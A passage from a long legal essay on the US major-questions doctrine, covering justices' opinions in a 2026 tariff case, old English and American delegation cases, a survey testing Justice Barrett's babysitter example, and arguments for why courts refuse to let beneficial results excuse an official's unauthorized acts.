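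Gorsuch argues that common sense cannot explain the Court's own decisions. Any English speaker knows that a law against drawing blood in the streets does not apply to a surgeon, but he argues that common sense cannot explain why nicotine is not a drug or why greenhouse gases are not air pollutants. He thinks the agencies in those cases had perfectly natural readings and lost because judges wanted clearer words. Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense was enough on its own, and that she and Gorsuch might disagree only about how clear Congress has to be. Levin takes this to mean that her support for the doctrine has become nominal.

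Kagan does not use the doctrine. She reads the provision and the rest of the statute, and applies a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress usually delegates. Gorsuch accused her of inconsistency, because she had argued for giving broad words their full breadth in the cases on vaccines, evictions, coal and student loans. He also thought her common sense closely resembled the doctrine and hoped she might be coming to accept it. Kagan replied that she had not adopted it.

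Levin calls Gorsuch's criticism odd, since a judge can read one broad statute widely and another narrowly when their contexts differ. That seems right, and Kagan had specific evidence about IEEPA, such as the ninety-eight other actions. But Gorsuch is also right that she counted the novelty and size of the claim against the President, as judges applying the doctrine do. In practice, Kagan uses these facts as clues to what Congress meant, whereas Gorsuch uses them to decide how much proof the President needs.

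Kavanaugh accepts that an executive action this large normally requires clear authorization, but he would make an exception for foreign affairs. He reasons that Congress usually gives Presidents wide discretion abroad, so a broad grant there is unsurprising and judges have no reason to presume that Congress meant less than it wrote. Trump had used the tariffs as a tool of foreign policy. For example, he taxed Indian goods in August 2025 because India was buying Russian oil, and lowered the rate in February 2026 after India, according to the Government, had agreed to stop.

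Gorsuch would limit the exception to powers that the President shares with Congress under the Constitution, such as those over the armed forces. The Government had conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch feared that Kavanaugh's exception would cover almost anything. It would exempt a statute that vaguely seemed to let the President borrow and spend money, if he could use the money to influence another country. The Court has not settled this. Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarizes an essay by Kristen Eichensehr of Harvard Law School, who thinks the opinions leave unclear how, or even whether, the doctrine will apply to such cases.

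Even judges who accept the same test can reach opposite results. Kavanaugh drew four questions from the earlier cases to decide whether an authorization is clear. Has the executive found a new power in an old statute? How did earlier officials read it? Does the power suit the official's expertise? Did Congress use plain language in an important provision, or hide the power in an obscure one? Kavanaugh thought all four answers favoured the President, but Gorsuch thought three went against the President. They disagreed mostly about how much weight to give the Nixon surcharge. Kavanaugh took it as evidence of an established practice, while Gorsuch considered it a single episode in eighty-five years.

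They may also differ about when to ask these questions. Sarinsky reads the six justices in the majority as holding that the doctrine applies, if it applies at all, only to a power that is new, transforms the official's role and has great economic and political significance. For the dissenters, significance alone triggers the doctrine, and novelty matters only in judging whether the authorization is clear. The doctrine therefore would not apply to a significant but familiar power under the majority's approach, while under Kavanaugh's it would apply and the power would probably satisfy it.

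Sarinsky also counts at least five justices, and plausibly eight, who treat the doctrine as an aid to finding a statute's best meaning. Five is a reasonable estimate, but eight is hard to support. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine is distinct from routine interpretation and matters only when the executive would otherwise have won, which sounds much closer to Gorsuch's view.

### Forks, liquor and an author's papers

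In her dissent in *West Virginia*, Kagan complained that the doctrine had "magically" appeared. Gorsuch replied in the tariff case that courts have demanded clear words for extraordinary powers for more than two centuries. His examples include *Hawtayne v Bourne*, where judges refused to find a power to borrow in an agent's general authority, and *Attwood v Munnings*, where they refused to find a power to accept bills for a joint venture. He also cites old cases about bodies and officials with public powers.

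In *Kirk v Nowill* (1786), Lord Mansfield held a by-law of the Company of Cutlers unlawful. Parliament had given the company broad authority over makers of knives and similar goods. The by-law let the company's officers search members' workshops for "deceitful and unworkmanly" cutlery, and the officers seized some forks. Mansfield said that taking away a member's property was an "extraordinary power" and that Parliament had not expressly given it to the company.

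In *Ex parte Burnett* (1857), the town of Cahaba, Alabama, charged $1,000 for a licence to sell liquor. James Burnett did not buy one, so the town fined him, then imprisoned him when he did not pay. Its charter let it make whatever by-laws it thought necessary for order and good government, and specifically let it license liquor sellers. The court still released him, holding that so high a fee amounted to a ban and that the charter gave the town no express power to prohibit the trade.

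*Entick v Carrington* (1765) is the most famous of the three. The English Secretary of State was investigating an author for seditious libel (attacking the government in print) and issued a warrant to seize his papers. Lord Camden declared the seizure unlawful. According to one report of the case, he said the law behind such a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". That principle is very close in spirit to the modern doctrine.

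The facts fit it less well. The Secretary of State's main argument was that his predecessors had long issued such warrants, so Camden was not choosing between a broad and a narrow reading of a statute. *Burnett* comes closest, because the charter's words did cover the subject. But a judge could have decided it the same way without a clear-statement rule, since a town that may license a trade would normally be expected to let the trade continue.

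The judges in these cases also meant something different by "extraordinary". They were suspicious of certain kinds of power, such as searching a workshop, confiscating property or putting people out of business, even when as little was at stake as in the seizure of forks. The Court's recent cases depend much more on how much is at stake. Tariffs fit the old pattern better than some of those cases do, because they take money from importers, whereas cancelling student loans costs only the Treasury.

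Barrett accepts part of Gorsuch's history. She thinks the old company cases and state cases show a legal convention that a sensible reader would consider when deciding what a statute most naturally means. She denies that they show the US Supreme Court adopting a strict rule of its own. Gorsuch also cites federal cases on early railroad regulators, including a 1909 case in which the Court said that an "enormous power" must be conferred in plain language. Barrett replies that the Court in those cases was trying to work out what the legislature had intended, and said so.

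Gorsuch has the better of the argument about how strict the old rule was. In 1837 a New York court refused to let a railway company declare 2,700 of its shares forfeit, and said that a grant of extraordinary authority needed express words. An English treatise of 1827 said that such authority could not be granted by implication. Both required a particular kind of wording, so the most natural reading would not have been enough. But these sources dealt with towns and companies, and applying their rule to the whole executive branch of a national government requires a further step in the argument.

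Gorsuch thinks lawyers forgot the rule because of *Chevron* deference, named after the 1984 case that established it. Under this approach, which the Court abandoned in 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute instead of demanding clear words. Gorsuch does have an answer to the charge that the doctrine appeared "magically", since courts have long been wary of unusual powers. But the idea that an agency needs clearer authority because billions of dollars are at stake is mostly recent.

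### Does it override what Congress enacted?

Kagan's more serious charge is that the Court has used the doctrine to deny powers that Congress actually granted. Members of Congress know they cannot predict the next pandemic or pollutant, so they sometimes choose general words on purpose and leave the details to people who will know more. If judges then refuse to apply those words to anything large, Congress does not get what it voted for.

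Gorsuch comes close to admitting this. He argues that common sense cannot explain the earlier cases, because a common-sense reading of the statutes gave the agencies a strong claim to the powers they wanted. He uses Barrett's term for such a rule, "dice-loading", and defends the rule because it favours the Constitution's division of powers. If he is right about the earlier cases, the doctrine changed their results, as Kagan says.

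His defence therefore depends on which mistake is worse. If a court wrongly refuses a power, Congress can pass a clearer statute, and a President who wants the power will sign it. If a court wrongly allows one, Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back over a veto. This difference is real, but a wrongful refusal can also be hard to correct. Congress may be too divided to pass the same grant twice, and in an emergency the new statute may come too late. Members who chose broad words the first time would also have to guess how much clearer the new ones must be.

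The private law of agency sometimes makes the principal bear the risk of an unclear grant. In *Ireland v Livingston*, the merchant who gave ambiguous orders for sugar had to accept his agent's honest reading of them. Under the major-questions doctrine, the delegate loses if the grant is unclear. This difference is easier to justify for a power to tax the whole economy than for a shipment of sugar, and even in private law courts applied a stricter rule to powers of attorney and borrowing. It is harder to justify when Congress plainly meant to leave a subject to an agency and the only objection is to how much the agency did.

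### Border barriers and a church in Texas

In *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church*, decided on 9 November 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that failing the major-questions test does not by itself mean an official has violated the Constitution, even though Gorsuch bases the doctrine on Article I.

A 1996 immigration statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set aside any legal requirement that would slow the building of barriers at the border. It also bars courts from hearing challenges to these waivers unless they allege a constitutional violation. In 2026 the Secretary waived environmental and conservation laws for a project in the Big Bend region of Texas. A river guide, an environmental group and an organization that looks after a historic church in Ruidosa sued. They argued that the Secretary lacked the clear authorization that the major-questions doctrine requires, and that this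 was a constitutional claim. A district judge agreed that the doctrine was a constitutional rule and stopped construction on 2 October.

The Supreme Court put the judge's order on hold. It reasoned that people who invoke the doctrine are claiming that an official has exceeded a statute, which it has long treated as different from claiming that an official has violated the Constitution. Several rules of interpretation reflect constitutional principles, such as the presumption that new laws do not apply to past conduct, but judges use them to decide what a statute means. "There is no such thing as a 'constitutional' major-questions claim", the Court wrote. Because it was ruling on a request for temporary relief, it found only that the Government was "exceedingly likely" to win on this point. Justice Jackson would have left the order in place.

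The decision is compatible with both Gorsuch's view and Barrett's, since a clear-statement rule is still a rule for reading statutes. In practice, it lets Congress keep the doctrine out of court by barring courts from hearing claims about a statute's limits. A year earlier, the Court had similarly refused to let the ranchers and officials who challenged the nuclear-waste licence in Texas use an ultra vires claim to get around the limits on who could sue.

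## Do ordinary people expect a delegate to ask before doing something big?

Justice Barrett defends the major-questions doctrine partly by appealing to how people normally understand each other. Researchers can test this claim by asking ordinary people.

Justice Barrett set out the argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court's student-loan case. A parent hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands her a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett accepted that the trip might fit the instruction literally, but thought it "highly doubtful" that it fitted a reasonable understanding of it. She wrote that permission to spend money on fun normally covers ice cream or a film, and that a parent willing to allow such a big trip would have given a much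 clearer instruction.

The answer could change if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, pointed out the suitcases or mentioned a budget of $2,000. It could also change if the babysitter were a grandparent or had taken the children on such trips before. Barrett also gave the example of a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock and sends a clerk to buy apples. The clerk has no authority to buy 1,000. This is close to the old English cases, in which judges asked what was usual in the trade.

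Barrett needs the example because she is a textualist, a judge who thinks courts should give a statute the meaning its words would have for a reasonable reader. She can't easily accept a rule that makes judges reject a statute's most natural reading. But the conflict disappears if people already understand a general permission to exclude very large acts, because a judge who expects clearer words from Congress is then reading the statute as anyone else would. Barrett says we expect a parent to make the important decisions herself because the parent is in charge, and we expect the same of Congress. She adds that her point is not to discourage parents from trusting babysitters.

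### Rollercoasters, card games and an alligator

Law professors Tobia, Walters and Slocum tested the example on the public in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024). They recruited 500 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of the 475 who passed simple attention checks.

The participants read about a parent who hired a babysitter from Saturday morning to Sunday night and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant then read one of five endings, all of which closed by saying that the children had fun. The participants chose whether the babysitter had "followed" or "violated" the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers later repeated the survey with 445 people and asked them whether they had children.

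| What the babysitter did | Reasonableness, first survey | Violated the instruction, first survey | Violated it, second survey | Violated it, parents in second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 6.84 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Played card games and never used the credit card | 5.83 | 49% | 30% | 26% |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 4.68 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
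| Rented a film only for himself | 3.32 | 85% | 81% | 79% |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 3.12 | 10% | 21% | 18% |

(For the film that only the babysitter watched, the paper's results table has 89 per cent, but its statistical analysis and discussion both give 85.)

Only 8 per cent of respondents thought the amusement-park trip broke the instruction, although respondents considered it less sensible than pizza and a film. The alligator is a more striking case. People rated it slightly less reasonable than the babysitter's private film, yet very few said it broke the instruction. Like courts, respondents judged permission separately from merit, but they read the permission much more broadly than Barrett had. They seem to have cared most about whether the money was spent on the children. The House of Lords drew a similar line in *Reckitt v Barnett*, where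 an attorney had paid his own debts from his principal's account.

Tobia and colleagues were surprised by the answers about card games, and suggest that people may object more to a delegate who does too little than to one who does too much. If so, judges who followed ordinary understanding would read general grants broadly, which is close to the opposite of the major-questions doctrine. But the result probably depends heavily on the wording. In Barrett's example, the parent hands over the card and asks the babysitter to make sure the children have fun. The parent in the survey says "Use this credit card", so a babysitter who never uses it has disobeyed, even if the children enjoyed the card games.

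### Do high stakes make words less clear?

Ilan Wurman, another law professor, defends the doctrine with a different claim about ordinary readers. He argues that people are less sure what a text means when more depends on it, so words that are clear enough for a small matter may not be clear enough for a large one. He relies on an example that philosophers use in debates about knowledge.

Bob and his wife are driving home on a Friday with money to deposit, but the queues at the bank are long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife says the bank might be closed, and he replies that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version little depends on the deposit, while in the other an important cheque will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday. Some philosophers think Bob knows the bank will be open in the first version but not in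 the second.

Tobia and colleagues gave each person in a separate group one of the two versions and analysed 469 answers. When little was at stake, 95 per cent said that Bob's claim to know was true, and when a lot was at stake, 86 per cent did. When the question also offered the option that Bob only thought he knew, the figures fell to 78 and 66 per cent. The stakes made some difference, but most people thought Bob knew in both versions. Earlier research by David Rose and others had found no effect in fifteen countries and small effects in four, including the United States.

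Wurman's argument depends more on whether the stakes affect how clear a text seems. Participants next read one of four versions of the bank's policy, which Bob's wife had found on its website. One said that the bank was open on Saturdays, and another said only "during regular business hours". People found some versions much clearer than others, but the researchers detected no effect of the stakes on any of them. Ryan Doerfler, who has written about high-stakes interpretation, objected that they should have asked whether the policy was clear to Bob, since he had something to lose. They did so in the second survey and again found no effect. For the "regular business hours" version, 61 per cent called the policy unclear when the stakes were high and 59 per cent when they were low.

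This is fair evidence against a large effect, but the survey could have missed a small one, because the two versions of the story and four versions of the policy split the participants into eight groups of about 60 people. The survey also didn't test whether people demand clearer permission when more is at stake, because an announcement of opening hours doesn't give anyone powers. Bob might find the website clear and still join the queue on Friday, because a mistake would be too serious.

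### Would you fire the babysitter?

The babysitter result surprised Ilya Somin, a law professor who had defended the doctrine on much the same ground as Barrett. In *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he admitted that the result was evidence against his view and that he had been wrong to assume most people shared his intuitions.

But Somin doubted that the trip greatly extended the babysitter's power. A parent who leaves her children with someone for a whole weekend has already given them sweeping authority, and probably trusts them a great deal. The extra money may not matter much either. Somin guessed that the hotel and tickets might cost $200 to $300, while the babysitter might charge $20 to $25 an hour, or $720 to $900 for 36 hours. Congress, by contrast, gives powers to agencies that its political opponents may control after the next election.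 He wanted surveys with many more examples, including some about laws and some in which the people involved had no reason to trust each other.

His point about trust is good, but it also counts against Barrett's use of the example. She chose a weekend babysitter because she thought the answer was obvious. If the relationship already implies wide discretion, her intuition was wrong, and a defender of the doctrine needs a better example.

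Josh Blackman, another law professor, was less willing to concede. In *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that he would be furious if a babysitter took his two young children on such a trip, and would almost certainly fire her. When he asked his own father what he would have done, his father said he would probably have called the police. Blackman wondered how many of the participants had children, and whether busy parents would spend five minutes on a survey for a dollar.

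Tobia and colleagues replied that the babysitter, not the parent, has to read the instruction. Textualists usually ask what a law means to a reasonable outsider, not to the people who wrote it. The second survey also gave them some support, since only 7 per cent of parents and 10 per cent of people who had hired a babysitter thought the trip broke the instruction. If the researchers spread respondents evenly over the five endings, only about 34 parents and 19 people who had hired a babysitter read the one about the amusement park. Even so, such low figures would be surprising if most parents agreed with Blackman.

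He may also have been judging whether the power was used well rather than whether it was authorized. An employer can fire someone for using an authorized power badly. Likewise, a parent could consistently think that the instruction allowed the trip and that no sensible person would have taken it.

### What the survey leaves open

The choice between "followed" and "violated" is awkward for testing a doctrine about authority. The manager in *Hawtayne v Bourne* violated no instruction, but his loan was unauthorized. Wurman also objected to the question and predicted that other questions would get very different answers. The researchers tried two in the second survey. Eighty-five per cent of respondents said the instruction "authorized" the amusement-park trip, and 57 per cent said an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it.

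The last figure is much lower, and arguably the most relevant to Barrett, who was writing about a reasonable understanding of the words. Tobia and colleagues suggest that participants may not imagine an ordinary person as someone who sticks closely to the text. That may be right, but it would be awkward for textualists, who say they read as ordinary people do. A majority still disagreed with Barrett, but the 43 per cent who did not are too many to dismiss her view as eccentric.

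The happy ending may also have influenced the answers, even though a good result does not create authority in agency law. All the respondents read that the children had fun, which was what the parent had asked for. They might have been stricter if they had judged the babysitter as she was packing the car, or if one of the children had come home with a broken arm.

The researchers also did not ask whether the babysitter should have phoned the parent first. Someone could easily believe that the instruction covered the trip and still expect a call before the babysitter took the children out of town. Asking is much harder for an agency than for a babysitter, since Congress can answer only by passing a law. The survey therefore measures how far people think a permission extends, but not when they expect a delegate to check first.

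A family is also a poor model for a legislature in other ways. A parent gives an instruction for one weekend to a person she has chosen, while a statute may last for decades and be administered by many officials. But Barrett chose the comparison. Tobia and colleagues doubt that a survey about real statutes would work better, because people's answers about climate rules would probably reflect their politics more than their understanding of the words.

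### If the other parent had taken them

In the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, Justice Gorsuch raised a different objection to the example. He agreed that the babysitter needed clearer permission, but he didn't think the meaning of the parent's words explained why. Rollercoasters are fun, so on a plain reading she did what the parent asked. In his view, the trip seems wrong only because we already accept a norm that someone using delegated power needs clear authority for anything extraordinary.

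To show this, he changed who receives the instruction. If one parent leaves the children with the other and gives the same instruction, the trip may well be fine, because the other parent is not a delegate. He also imagined a babysitter on a kibbutz, an Israeli community where everyone raises the children together, and thought the answer there was far from obvious.

Barrett herself had used the example of the other parent in 2023 to argue that the balance of power between two people affects what their words mean. In the tariff case, she replied that Gorsuch was attacking "a straw man", because her reasonable reader uses legal conventions and the Constitution as well as common sense.

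Gorsuch and Barrett agree more than their tone suggests, since both think the relationship makes the difference. Gorsuch calls this a norm that judges apply to the words, while Barrett counts it as part of the context that gives the words their meaning. The survey is awkward for both, because more than nine in ten participants did not apply the norm about babysitters that Gorsuch called "deeply rooted in our society". His case for the doctrine doesn't depend on being right about this, because he bases it on the Constitution and not on what people expect. He also complained that Barrett had offered no evidence about those expectations.

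Barrett can answer that her reasonable reader knows how the American government works, and that nobody in the survey was thinking about Congress. This defends her theory against the survey, but it makes her babysitter example much less useful, because the presumption would then come from knowledge of the Constitution and get little support from ordinary conversation. Tobia and colleagues also warn that if a judge can credit the ordinary reader with unlimited legal knowledge, that reader will end up agreeing with the judge.

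Another possible basis is how Congress writes laws. Barrett cited a 2013 study by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, in which more than 60 per cent of the congressional staff surveyed said that drafters usually intend Congress, not agencies, to settle important policy questions. Tobia and colleagues consider this weak support and cite other research finding that Congress often leaves major questions to agencies in vague language. A textualist would also be uneasy about relying on the survey, because it concerns what drafters intend rather than what they write.

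The babysitter study tested only one example on two online samples, so it cannot settle how people understand delegation in general. But Barrett chose that example, and the study is direct evidence against her view of it. Unless better surveys reverse the result, judges who presume that a general grant of authority excludes very large acts need a justification other than ordinary meaning.

Strict limits on a delegate's authority may well be justified even if they don't match how ordinary people talk. Crocker defended strict limits on a mine agent's borrowing because he wanted to protect the owners from ruin, not because he thought they reflected ordinary speech. But under such a rule, a parent or a Congress that chooses broad words on purpose, and expects people to read them in the ordinary way, will have granted less than it meant to.

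## Why does the law refuse to count the benefits?

If ordinary speech doesn't explain why courts hold delegates to strict limits, courts need another justification. It has to be a good one when an overreach would save lives, because a judge who blocks the overreach should be able to explain why to the people it would have helped. The US Supreme Court has had to give that explanation in two pandemic cases and one about a wartime strike.

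### Evictions, vaccines and steel

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress banned some evictions for 120 days and then let the ban lapse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, replaced it with a ban covering rented homes nationwide. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the CDC then extended it three more times. Landlords sued. In June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh voted to leave the ban in place for its last few weeks so that aid for tenants could go out in an orderly way, although he thought the CDC had exceeded its powers. The ban expired on 31 July, and three days later the CDC imposed a similar one.

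In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the CDC's latest ban on evictions. The majority accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the Delta variant. But it wrote that the American system "does not permit agencies to act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends", and that Congress had to decide whether the public interest justified another ban. Justice Breyer, dissenting, counted the benefits. The country had about 150,000 new cases a day, and the CDC had cited studies that traced over 433,000 cases and over 10,000 deaths to the end of earlier state bans. He noted that the landlords who sued said they had lost thousands of dollars in rent, but that Congress had provided more than $46.5 billion to help tenants pay what they owed.

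In January 2022 the Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. The government estimated that the rule would save over 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. The states and businesses opposing it said it would cost billions of dollars and make hundreds of thousands of people leave their jobs. The majority declined to weigh either the benefits or the costs, saying "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs," as quoted in the National Association of Attorneys General's report on the case. Justice Gorsuch added that the question before the Court was "who holds the power" to respond to the pandemic, not how to respond.

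Benefits had some relevance in both cases because the judges were ruling on temporary orders, for which they normally consider who would suffer from each outcome and where the public interest lies. In the eviction case, even the majority mentioned that many landlords had modest means and that the government had had three more months to distribute aid. So although good results cannot make an unlawful act lawful, they can affect how quickly a court stops it, as they did for Kavanaugh in June.

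The eviction ruling cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because almost every weapon needed steel. He reported this to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. The companies sued. Two statutes let a President seize property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and called one statute's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

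The Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Black reasoned that a President's power to issue such an order had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress could have ordered the same seizure. According to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the dissenters believed that the military and economic emergency justified the seizure. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

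### Five arguments for refusing

The opinions in these cases, and Gorsuch's opinion in the 2026 tariff case, contain at least five arguments against letting good results make up for missing authority. Judges often don't distinguish between them, but the arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The grantor keeps every power that the grant does not give away. Deciding whether to use a power is part of having it. | A delegate who uses a withheld power takes a decision that belongs to the grantor, even if he decides well. |
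| Bias | If good results could justify an act, the delegate would usually be the one predicting them. People tend to overrate plans that extend their own power. | Delegates would judge their own cases, and too favourably. |
| Recovery | A delegate who wins a power once will use it again, and so will his successors. Some grantors find it much harder to take a power back than to grant it. | A court should not concede a doubtful power because its first use was good. |
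| Process | The proper procedure brings deliberation, consent and stability. | An act that skips the procedure loses these, even if the policy is the same. |
| Error | Courts and delegates have to go by how an act looks at the time. Some acts that look good do harm. | A rule that validated good acts would let harmful ones through and encourage more of them. |

*Youngstown* is an unusually clear case for the ownership argument, because Congress had already considered the power that Truman used. In 1947 the House of Representatives voted by more than three to one against letting Presidents seize industries in such emergencies. Opponents apparently feared that seizures would interfere with collective bargaining, and both unions and employers disliked the idea. A judge who counted only the steel that the seizure would produce would have overlooked the harm to bargaining, which mattered to Congress.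 Justice Douglas added that the government must pay for property it takes and only Congress can raise the funds, so Truman was running up a bill that Congress would have to pay. The mine owners in *Hawtayne v Bourne* could have made much the same objection to their manager's loan.

Justice Frankfurter stated the bias argument best. An official claims an exceptional power only when he can point to some great public interest, so if that interest were enough to stop judges from asking whether he had the power, they would never ask. The CDC ran into a similar problem. The only limit its lawyers could name on its power was that it had to consider a measure necessary. The majority asked whether it could also order free grocery deliveries, computers or internet access, any of which would have helped some people during a pandemic.

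Justice Robert Jackson supported the bias argument by comparing Germany, France and Britain. Germany's 1919 constitution let the President suspend basic rights whenever he judged that public order was in danger. German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good. In France only parliament could grant emergency powers. British ministers had enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are safe only if someone other than the executive controls them. His conclusion is plausible, though three countries are a small sample and Weimar Germany had many other problems.

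The delegate's bias cannot fully explain the refusal to count benefits, because a judge could weigh them instead. The explanation must also assume that judges would weigh them badly or have no right to do so. The majority in the vaccine case said that such tradeoffs were for those "chosen by the people through democratic processes", which is again an argument about ownership.

The recovery argument rests mainly on Gorsuch's point about the presidential veto. In the tariff case, the government accepted before the Supreme Court that a ruling for President Trump would give later Presidents the same freedom. Gorsuch said that one of them might then tax petrol-driven cars to fight climate change, and he asked what President would willingly give up such a power. The argument is weaker where whoever granted the power, such as a mine's owners or the British Parliament, can easily take it back.

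Gorsuch argued that passing a law draws on the judgment of many representatives, and that laws needing such broad support tend to last, so people can plan their lives around them. By contrast, President Trump raised one of the tariff rates on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent in less than a week, and to 125 per cent the next day. Douglas acknowledged in 1952 that while Congress holds its hearings, an emergency may take its toll in wages, in war production "and perhaps even lives". He accepted this because the framers had divided power to prevent arbitrary rule, not to promote efficiency. The argument from legislative process hardly applies to private grantors, however. A man who owns a mine outright may refuse a loan on a whim, and his manager still has no power to take it.

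Douglas also gave a version of the error argument. He noted that a "kindly President" had seized the mills to keep them open and give the workers a raise, but another President might use the same power to hold wages down and break the unions. The eviction case shows how tolerating one unauthorized act can lead to another. In June the Court left the CDC's ban in place because it was about to end, and in August the CDC imposed a new one. The CDC had some excuse, because the virus had spread quickly over the summer. The new ban would have covered fewer than 20 per cent of American counties in June, but by late August it covered more than 90 per cent.

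### How reliable would a delegate have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows what the error argument depends on. Suppose delegates carry out 100 unauthorized acts that all look good at the time. Each act that turns out to be good produces 1 unit of benefit, and each harmful one causes 10 units of harm.

| Good acts | Harmful acts | Total gain | Total loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
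| 80 | 20 | 80 | 200 | −120 |
| 91 | 9 | 91 | 90 | +1 |
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 50 | +45 |

With 80 good acts out of 100, a rule that validated them all would do serious damage, although four out of five delegates were right. With 95 it would do good. If *G* is the gain from a good act and *L* the loss from a harmful one, the rule breaks even when the share of good acts is

*L* / (*L* + *G*) = 10 / 11, or about 91 per cent.

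A court could try to improve these odds by examining each act. In the first row, judges who allowed every good act would still have to stop 12 of the 20 harmful ones to break even, and by assumption the harmful acts look as good as the rest.

The formula also bears on whether large powers need stricter rules than small ones. If an act's possible gain and loss both grow a thousandfold, the break-even share stays at 91 per cent. It rises only if the loss grows faster than the gain. With a loss of 100 units and a gain of 1, for example, about 99 acts in 100 would have to be good. So the error argument supports special suspicion of powers that can go badly wrong or are hard to undo, but not of a power merely because billions of dollars are involved.

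In practice, the delegate can often ask for permission, so the choice is rarely between an unauthorized act and nothing. Suppose that, out of 100 proposed acts, each good one gains one unit and each harmful one loses ten. The grantor approves every good act and rejects every harmful one, but takes so long that each good act gains only half a unit. With 95 good acts, asking gains 47.5 units and acting without permission gains 45. With 99 good acts, asking gains 49.5 and acting without permission gains 89. Real grantors also make mistakes, which would lower the figures for asking. Still, in this example, waiting for permission loses a lot only if the delegate is very reliable.

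The error argument therefore gets weaker as delegates get better, and it would have no force against a delegate who never made a mistake. The bias argument weakens in the same way. The ownership argument does not depend on reliability. Even if Truman had been certain to run the mills well, he would still have been using a power that Congress had considered and refused him. But the ownership argument doesn't measure how much the lack of authority matters. A court can use it to conclude that the CDC's ban was invalid, but not to decide whether keeping the decision with Congress would justify 10,000 deaths.

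### The case for experts and for speed

Justice Kagan defended expertise in her dissent in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), a U.S. Supreme Court case about coal-fired power. She wrote that members of Congress often know too little about a subject to regulate it sensibly, and delegate because they realize this. The Court did not "have a clue about how to address climate change", she wrote in a passage that The San Juan Daily Star reported, yet it had made itself the decision-maker on climate policy.

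Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, presumed that Congress means to make major policy decisions itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), an advocacy group, pointed out that he and Justice Kagan gave incompatible accounts of Congress, and it read the word "presume" as a tacit admission that the majority's account was a fiction.

Kagan has a good objection to judges who use the five arguments to shrink a grant that Congress deliberately made broad. She thought that the statute, on its most natural reading, authorized the plan, not that an agency may act without authority because it knows best. Her dissent ends with the claim, quoted in Reason, that Congress knows what mix of legislation and agency action leads to good policy and that "Courts should be modest." This is itself an argument from ownership. Her remark about judges' ignorance is also a reason not to ask them whether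 an unauthorized climate rule did enough good to stand.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go much further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), arguing that legislatures and courts are too slow and too poorly informed to control a modern executive, especially in a crisis. They think elections and public opinion restrain Presidents more than law does, and that fear of tyranny makes lawyers overrate legal limits. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they had already attacked the idea behind the recovery argument, doubting that emergency powers generally outlast their emergencies. American governments have relaxed many wartime restrictions after the wars ended.

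They are right that powers do not always become permanent, so anyone making the recovery argument has to show why a particular power would, as Gorsuch did for tariffs. Public opinion, which they also point to, is less convincing as a replacement for legal limits. Voters can punish a President who overreaches and fails, but they have much less power over a President who will not run again or an agency official whose name they don't know.

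The argument from speed is harder to answer, because some delays do kill people. Jackson's answer was that Congress can give powers in advance. In 1939 the Attorney General listed 99 statutes granting the executive special powers for wars and emergencies. This answer works for emergencies that a legislature can prepare for, such as strikes and epidemics. The need for speed is then a reason for a wider grant or a faster way of asking for one, and a legislature that refuses both has made its choice. Jackson's answer fails when nobody foresaw the emergency and the grantor cannot act in time. In those cases a strict rule does some harm, and its defenders have to say, as Douglas did, that the rule is worth keeping anyway.

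### Does knowing better give someone authority?

A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who asked in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) what could justify one person's authority over another. His usual test, the normal justification thesis, starts from the reasons people already have. Someone has authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by following their directions than by deciding for yourself. A patient who wants to recover, for example, will usually do better to take the dose a doctor prescribes than to calculate one. The prescription then replaces the patient's own weighing of the evidence, rather than being one more consideration to weigh.

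This seems to be a problem for the ownership argument. Landlords and tenants had their own reasons to avoid spreading a deadly virus, and the CDC knew far more about it than they did. If obeying the eviction ban would have helped them act on those reasons better, Raz's test seems to give the CDC some authority over them, regardless of what the 1944 statute allowed.

One reply is that a single good result would not satisfy Raz's test, which is whether people do better by following an authority over a range of cases, including those in which the authority is wrong. A delegate who does good once by exceeding his powers has not shown this, so the question is again whether he is reliable. This reply works against most actual cases of beneficial overreach, but it would not work against a delegate with a long and excellent record.

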